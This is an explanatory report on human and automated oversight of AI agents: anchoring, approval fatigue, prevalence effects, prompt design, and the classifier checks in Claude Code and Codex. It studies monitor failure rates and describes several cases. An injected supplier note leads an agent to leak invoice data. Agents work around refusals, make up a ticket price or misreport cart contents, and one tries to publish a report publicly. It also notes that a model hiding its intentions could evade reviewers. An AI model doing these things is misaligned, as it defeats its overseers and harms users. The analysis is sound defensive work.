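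These people had relevant jobs, a financial incentive and an explicit warning. They had no feedback on whether their choices were right and no guidance on when to override the AI, which participants asked for in later interviews. Interviewees also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't be relied on to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

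The kitchenware company could instruct its bookkeeper to "refuse if the customer has had three refunds this year, whatever the agent recommends." "Check whether this refund is reasonable" would be a poor instruction because it doesn't specify when to overrule the agent. The company could also compare her overrides across customers, because a single override rarely reveals a bias.

### Seeing the proposal first

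Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. If the agent proposes a 50-euro refund for a chipped pan, the bookkeeper still decides the amount, but she may settle on 35 euros when she would have offered 20 without the proposal.

Researchers often measure the effect of a proposal by the "weight of advice":

*w* = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

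Here *w* is (35 − 20) / (50 − 20), or 0.5, so she has moved halfway towards the agent's figure. A value of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Moving towards good advice is sensible, so a high weight alone isn't evidence of a mistake, but it is a problem when people move just as far towards bad advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, and its estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did. But in about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct judgment after the AI gave them wrong advice. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure and weaker among more experienced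 experts.

That experiment always showed the advice alongside the image, so its results can't show how much the order mattered. *First Impressions* (2026) tested the order directly with AI summaries and user reviews of products. The summaries had more effect on people's ratings when they came before the reviews than after them. The reviews had the same effect in either position.

### What deciding first costs and gains

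An obvious remedy is to have the person decide before seeing the proposal. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's conclusions and could then revise it.

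Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, their accuracy was:

| | Saw the AI at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's took no longer than the other group, at roughly 190 seconds per image. But they hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's, and they rated it less useful. They may have anchored on their own initial diagnoses instead of the AI's.

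By these figures, deciding first prevents 4 errors in every 100 cases where the AI is wrong and adds 2 in every 100 where it is right. If all errors are equally bad, it is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If releasing a bad payment costs $1,000 and blocking a good one costs $20, as for the wholesaler earlier, it is worthwhile once about 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong. The differences between the groups are small and uncertain, and results from X-rays may not apply to invoices. Still, this rough calculation suggests that deciding first suits large payments better than routine ones.

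Seeing the proposal first is less harmful when the AI is stronger, because being drawn towards an adviser that is usually right mostly helps. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 doctors working on written medical cases. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders could be chance, but the AI-first group did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

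These doctors were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists were. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One possible reason is that the system compared the two sets of answers and criticised each diagnosis, which gave the doctors something to respond to.

When the doctor answered first, the AI received those answers along with the case and became anchored on them. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. The model was a version of GPT-4, and newer models may be less prone to this. A simple remedy is for the software to have the agent record its conclusion before it receives the person's, and to reveal the agent's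 conclusion only after the person has recorded their own.

A bookkeeper who approves an agent's payments can't form an opinion about a payment before she knows it exists. But she can see the invoice and the order before she sees the agent's recommendation, and enter the amount she thinks is due. The software would then have to alert her only if her figure differed from the agent's.

### When to check in

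A co-pilot that asks about every small step is tiresome, but one that asks only at the end may have built an hour's work on an early mistake. Zhou and colleagues developed their method for placing checkpoints, described earlier, from a study in which eight people supervised commercial agents. Seven disliked being asked only at the end. Six said that when they had a button to take control, they were unsure when to look, so they either watched constantly or missed errors.

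Zhou and colleagues found that one of the most common errors was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In a travel task, for example, the activity list gave 4 July as the start date while the screen showed 9 July. A check should therefore show the person the state of the booking or payment, taken from the website or the bank, and not only the agent's account of it.

In the main experiment, checks during the task saved time even though there were more of them. Each took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because participants had only the latest steps to consider. They also spent less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants preferred checking during the task, and 7 preferred checking only at the end.

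A reliable agent needs fewer checks, but people may misjudge how many. Agents often failed at the supposedly trivial task of filling a shopping cart, although participants expected easy tasks to need little checking.

Checking the plan early is often the most useful check. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. A misunderstanding or an unsuitable approach can be visible in the plan before work begins, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. Unrequested changes appear only once the agent is working, so checking the plan can't replace the later decision on each consequential step.

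### When the role is safest

A co-pilot is safest when the person has skill or knowledge that the agent lacks. The person may be more skilled, as with the birds, but agents are improving quickly and that advantage may not last. Private knowledge is a longer-lasting advantage, because even a very good agent can't know that the bookkeeper agreed a discount by phone unless someone records it. If she has only the invoice and order that the agent has already compared, her review may add little except delay and the occasional wrong refusal.

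A co-pilot also needs work that is slow enough for a person to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users must also pursue their own goals while judging each step as an expert would and anticipating its effects. The paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but the pathologists' greater reliance on AI under time pressure supports it. A co-pilot is much better suited to a payment that can wait until the afternoon than to a price change that must happen within seconds.

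Finally, requests have to be few enough for the person to consider each one properly. At three minutes each, the kitchenware company's roughly 20 payments a week take the bookkeeper about an hour, including comparing every invoice with its order and calling a supplier if something looks odd. The wholesaler's 1,000 would take 50 hours, so it would have to hire another reviewer or use the agent as a co-pilot only for its largest and most unusual payments.

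## What people catch when asked to approve

A bookkeeper with 20 payments a week has time to read each request, but developers who work with coding agents may answer dozens or hundreds a day. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, compared with the 39% of plans mentioned earlier.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

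An approval rate can't show how many harmful actions got through. Anthropic also had a reason to stress these figures, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check by default. Experiments and surveys, which are better evidence, suggest that approvers miss harmful actions because they tire of similar prompts, trust the agent too readily, rarely come across a real error, and can't see enough of the context.

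### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many similar permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how software practitioners handle agents' requests for approval, based on 18 interviews and a later survey with 115 responses, 107 of which covered permissions. Of those 107 respondents, who could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they read nothing at all when they had three hours to deliver some work.

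The true figures are probably worse, since few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve. But about 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This approach is sensible if people can tell which requests are risky.

Some of their limits don't need an approval prompt. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator powers. People who are that sure could set a standing rule that forbids the action, which would keep them from approving it when they're tired.

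Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a preference, because they may reflect habit or a deadline. This is a problem for systems that turn a user's past approvals into standing rules, as Yan suggested for messages to a familiar recipient. Yan would have the user confirm each new rule, but someone who has stopped reading prompts may confirm the rule without reading it.

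Even a refusal can be ambiguous. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend offering separate answers for "don't read my password file" and "don't try anything that needs my password".

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

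General carelessness doesn't explain these habits. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action. As mentioned earlier, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one type without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

The developers were most careful about requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about requests to access the internet and connected tools, which 36% often approved that way. Reading code closely doesn't catch such actions, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

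Developers who knew about the danger didn't review more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. Perhaps people who approve carelessly also see more go wrong. Whatever the reason, telling developers about past problems probably won't be enough to make them review more carefully.

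Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This is only a correlation in a survey of volunteers, but a diff does give the reader something specific to check.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. It doesn't depend on tiredness, so it can affect even the first approval of the day. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

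In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it couldn't find the price. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of them found the right answer.

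In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. A third participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but let it continue, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

These sessions lasted an hour and the participants knew researchers were watching, so they would probably have checked less in daily work. Some saw the warning sign and went ahead anyway, so making problems visible isn't always enough.

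### When real errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss something that rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

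Less harm still gets through with a more reliable agent, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. In 1,000 images with 500 targets, a 7% miss rate leaves 35 unnoticed, while in 1,000 images with 10 targets, a 30% miss rate leaves 3. The wholesaler, with 1% of payments bad, would therefore be unwise to rely on a miss rate from a test in which half were bad.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together. The service's radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than the six missed in that session.

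Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that groups showed the same effect as individuals. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but it didn't reduce misses in a condition where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. A majority will usually miss a target that each reviewer is likely to miss. For example, if three independent reviewers each miss 60% of bad payments, a majority vote will miss about 65%. If any one of them can block a payment, they miss about 22%, but they also block more good payments.

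*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which several remedies failed to remove the effect: showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, splitting the image into two halves, and making people wait before they could answer. A permission prompt that greys out its "approve" button for five seconds may therefore do little to help people catch rare errors.

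Planting known targets worked better in a study by Becker and colleagues, who asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only a tenth of the displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets and gave feedback after each, and false alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they had to resemble the real ones.

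Airport security already uses a similar method, inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. A company that plants bad payments to measure its bookkeeper's miss rate might therefore also lower it. But if the company plants only duplicate invoices, the bookkeeper will probably get better at spotting duplicates but not forgeries.

### A simulated day of errands

If people answer prompts badly, they could instead decide in advance, when nothing is interrupting them. Yan tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the simulated day of errands described earlier. The day included 18 actions, 11 of which were required for its tasks.

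The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to phone the airport, add travel insurance for $12, buy a lounge pass for $25, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or denied each action. For another, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

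| | Approval of every action | Automated referral | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection, about 20 percentage points less than asking people to approve every action. That gap was still reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap with automated referral was less certain. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later to enlarge that group, but the result was similar among the 94 people from the original random assignment.

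The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%). These rules turned 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those (two-thirds). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and the 16 "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

That approval rate may be high partly because some participants who strongly objected to an action had already forbidden it and so never saw the prompt. But this can't explain the low figure for blocked overreach, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

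It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups felt highly in control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they blocked. Stated preferences were also a weak guide to what people approved. Before the simulation, participants said what they wanted the assistant to do in several example cases. The rule-writers later approved 24 of 56 prompts for overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

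For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action without stopping anything the tasks required. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", which looks like the cautious middle option. Participants couldn't have known the outcome in advance, and a broad ban can also block actions a task requires. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. A narrower rule, such as "never post publicly about my travel", would avoid much of that problem.

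In the automated referral group, 7 of the 10 prompts were about overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for the people who approved everything. The group blocked no more overreach, even though it had fewer prompts and overreach was more common among them. Fatigue and rarity therefore can't fully explain why people approved it. Some may have liked what the assistant offered.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In each group, at least 84% of those asked to approve the nearly harmless phone call to the airport did so. Excluding that call, the approval rates for overreach fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the order of the table. The participants also had none of their own money or private data at stake, and might have been more careful with their own in real life.

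### Harmless steps, forbidden result

Sometimes even an attentive person can't give a good answer, because the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

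The information missing from an approval request may also lie several steps back. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has hidden instructions in one supplier's note, which lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

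An agent asks to send a file to an auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is unremarkable, but approving the request would send what the user prohibited. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a series of steps that each look permitted produce a result the user has forbidden. A rule about recipients wouldn't catch it, and neither would a careful reader who sees only the last step.

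The study tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960. The simplest prompt briefly described the action. Another added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The "full log" also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in chronological order. The "consequence summary" contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the auditor example, it would state that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user still had to judge whether this broke the instructions.

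| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this further gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People answered about five seconds faster with the summary than with the log.

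Better prompts also made people refuse more legitimate requests. If the wholesaler replaced plain prompts with consequence summaries, and its reviewer caught bad payments and blocked good ones at the same rates as the volunteers, then over 1,000 payments, 10 of them bad, the reviewer would stop about 3 more bad payments and 58 more good ones. The reviews would also take nearly five extra hours. If a bad payment costs $1,000 and a wrongly blocked one costs $20, the change would save about $3,080 and cost about $1,170 plus the extra time, so it would probably be worthwhile. But when bad payments are this rare, the reviewer might catch a smaller share of them than the volunteers did.

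The summary didn't help with unsafe requests where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with the summary and the same number with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others on its way to the auditor.

### Faster checks and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise an agent's work. Participants judged whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions.

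The questions differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages people to judge an answer by the steps, but an agent can follow a sensible plan, open the right website and still read the price for the wrong day.

The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to the agent's log and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the ordinary one. The results were mixed:

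| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. These differences are imprecise because there were only 12 participants. Still, misplaced confidence could keep a reviewer from asking a colleague before releasing a payment.

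The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface still showed a check mark. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by building their summaries from a separate record of tool calls and of which files came from which. In their study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the summary than with the log.

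However, Hossain and colleagues showed the volunteers only correct summaries. In a separate test, the software that would produce such summaries in practice flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to classify the other six. If it missed the link between the raw invoice rows and report.csv, the auditor request would look harmless again, perhaps more convincingly than before. Someone still needs to test how often people notice a wrong summary.

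### What the better designs have in common

The prompts that helped people most gave them a specific comparison to make. A consequence summary shows the user's instructions beside the effect of the action, and a diff shows the old version beside the new one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends organising an agent's actions by the user's goals instead of listing them in time order. If a prompt only shows more of what the agent does, the person still has to find the step that matters.

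As with checks on an agent's progress, the evidence should come from the shop, the bank or the harness's record, not only from the agent. The person should be able to open that record, and missing evidence should be marked as missing.

Finally, the agent should ask for approval only when the decision is still open. A "never" rule can block actions the user would always refuse, and the agent can take harmless actions without asking. The user will then see fewer prompts, which should reduce fatigue, and a larger share of them will deserve a refusal. Yan's referral group shows that this may not be enough on its own.

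For the kitchenware company, a poor prompt would be "Pay invoice for 4,200 euros? Yes / No". A better one would quote the bookkeeper's instruction to pay only invoices that match an order, and show the order's total next to the invoice's. It would also show that the account number differs from the one the company paid last time. If the harness couldn't find the order, the prompt would leave the order's total visibly blank. The bookkeeper would need perhaps half a minute to read the prompt, and she would know to phone the supplier before answering.

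## The agent as default

Even a well-designed prompt takes the bookkeeper half a minute per payment. When the agent is the default, it makes the ordinary payments alone and she handles only the exceptions. The safety of this arrangement depends largely on how the exceptions reach her.

Without a check, she learns about a bad payment from the bank statement or an angry supplier, when she can only try to get the money back. An automated check is a program or model that looks at each payment before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to her. On the wholesaler's illustrative figures, it cuts the bad payments that go out from 10 a week to 1.

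The coding agent Claude Code has a "bypass permissions" mode, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a "Full Access" mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI trains the model to follow its policies even in Full Access mode, but that the user's computer no longer enforces any limits.

Agents that act by default, subject to an automated check, are becoming the usual starting point. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can switch back, but many people now have an agent in the default role because that is the initial setting.

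### How auto mode decides

Claude Code allows actions that its fixed list or folder rule marks as safe. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second pass reasons through the case only if the first flags the action, which saves time and money on the many actions that are clearly fine.

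The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

One drawback is that if a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the explanations and results, it was worse at detecting overreach. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

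The agent normally keeps working after a block. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run. The limit matters because every new attempt is another chance for a harmful action to get past the check. If the check missed 11% of harmful attempts, and each attempt were independent, at least one of three would get through about 30% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

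The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### What the check missed in March 2026

Anthropic's first published results, from March 2026, cover three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach that employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged later, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

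| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is about 9 cases in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only overreach that a person noticed, and overreach that people miss may also be harder for a classifier to catch. The set can't show whether the classifier does better than people, because people had already caught some of these actions, which is how they got into the set.

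Suppose one action in a thousand is overreach. Out of 10,000 actions, the full check would stop 8 of the 10 bad ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. That would be intolerable if every block interrupted a person, but most only make the agent try again.

Under the same assumption, the second pass avoids about 810 needless blocks but lets roughly one more bad action through. That tradeoff is worthwhile for edits to a test program, but a company might prefer the stricter first pass for payments or live databases and accept the retries.

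Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved a mistake about consent, as described earlier, and the company had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off every approval prompt, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action.

### Codex and its reviewer

Codex works in a sandbox, where its actions run without review. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a mode called Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person.

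Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer instead approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Auto-review resembles auto mode in outline but makes a different choice about what the reviewer sees. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation, sets out the details, and Trębacz and colleagues supply the test results:

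| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
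| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

Codex's reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could find out where a job number came from, but it would have to read text that an attacker may have written. The percentages don't show which design is better, because the two companies used different tests, and artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

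A Codex user can approve an action that the reviewer refused, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. For example, a bookkeeper who approves one payment this way has not approved the next payment to the same account. The reviewer also checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

OpenAI reports that its testers could, in some cases, mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. They add that it isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

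The same gap can let honest mistakes through. Suppose the kitchenware company's check reviews payments but not edits to the supplier list. The agent replaces a supplier's account number with a wrong one, and the edit counts as routine record-keeping. A week later the agent pays "the usual account", and the check doesn't flag the payment. Auto mode has a similar gap because its classifier doesn't review edits inside the project folder. The developer can undo such an edit, but only after noticing it.

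OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. On OpenAI's own network, Codex can reach expected addresses, can't reach forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The documentation also advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox or write narrow rules for common safe commands, so that the reviewer isn't mainly approving routine requests.

### Agents that are always on

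A coding agent usually starts when a developer gives it a task. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents in ChatGPT that keep running and look for work themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its owner connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Owners can write custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

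In practice, agents hold several roles. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that when a dot has no task, it has read-only access to its owner's apps, so it can search for something useful to do but can't send or change anything. Actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must pass an automated review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent.

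A dot still needs its owner's approval for some steps. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and held it until he approved it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests the refund once the owner agrees. This dot acts as the default when it searches, but as a co-pilot when it claims the refund.

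In that December 2026 announcement, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT's Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for large organisations. It has also tested specialist versions for procurement and invoice processing, so the kitchenware company's agent is now a plausible example.

The published miss rates are a weak guide to such agents because they come from coding, where a reviewer can inspect version histories, test suites and formal commands. An email to a supplier has none of these, and whether it promises too much may depend on an unrecorded conversation.

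### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The most striking evidence for an automated check comes from the experiment cited in earlier sections. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

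The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The testers caught fewer of them as a session went on, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
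|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so 110 got past both. If their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, we would expect them to catch about 16 (13.6%). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if each case were separate. But if many testers saw the same few commands, one that looked harmless could account for much of the gap.

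Either way, this human check added little. The classifier alone missed 11.0% of the commands, and the two together missed 10.4%.

In the wholesaler's case, the poorly performing human reviewer was earlier worth having for any payment where a mistake would cost more than about $1,170. But if the automated check has already removed 89% of the bad payments, and the reviewer catches only 5% of the rest, the break-even loss rises to roughly $28,000. A second look from the same kind of reviewer at the same kind of prompt is then worthwhile only for very large payments.

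### Why the gap may be smaller in real work

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a database, and they lacked the familiarity with the system that lets a developer see that a command is wrong. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but probably not enough to make up for this.

The planted command was also unrelated to the task, which may have helped the classifier, since it compares each action with what the user asked for. Real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving taken a step too far. Anthropic's miss rate on the 52 real cases was 17%, compared with 11% here, but with such a small sample the true rates could be the same.

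The 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers applies when one bad request arrives among many routine ones, as developers usually encounter them, and not to human review in general. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76% of unsafe requests when the prompt explained the consequences, though they had few decisions to make and half of the requests were unsafe, which makes careful reading much easier. A company can arrange the review of its largest payments differently from the routine approvals developers see.

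Anthropic tested its own product while preparing to make it the default, and chose which comparison to run. It had no obvious reason to give the human reviewers a better prompt. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for these objections to fully explain. The classifier is very likely better than a human at reviewing a stream of routine prompts.

Evidence from real sessions points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

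Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A developer about to change a live system has good reason to turn on approval prompts, which would put more dangerous sessions in the manual group even if approval helped.

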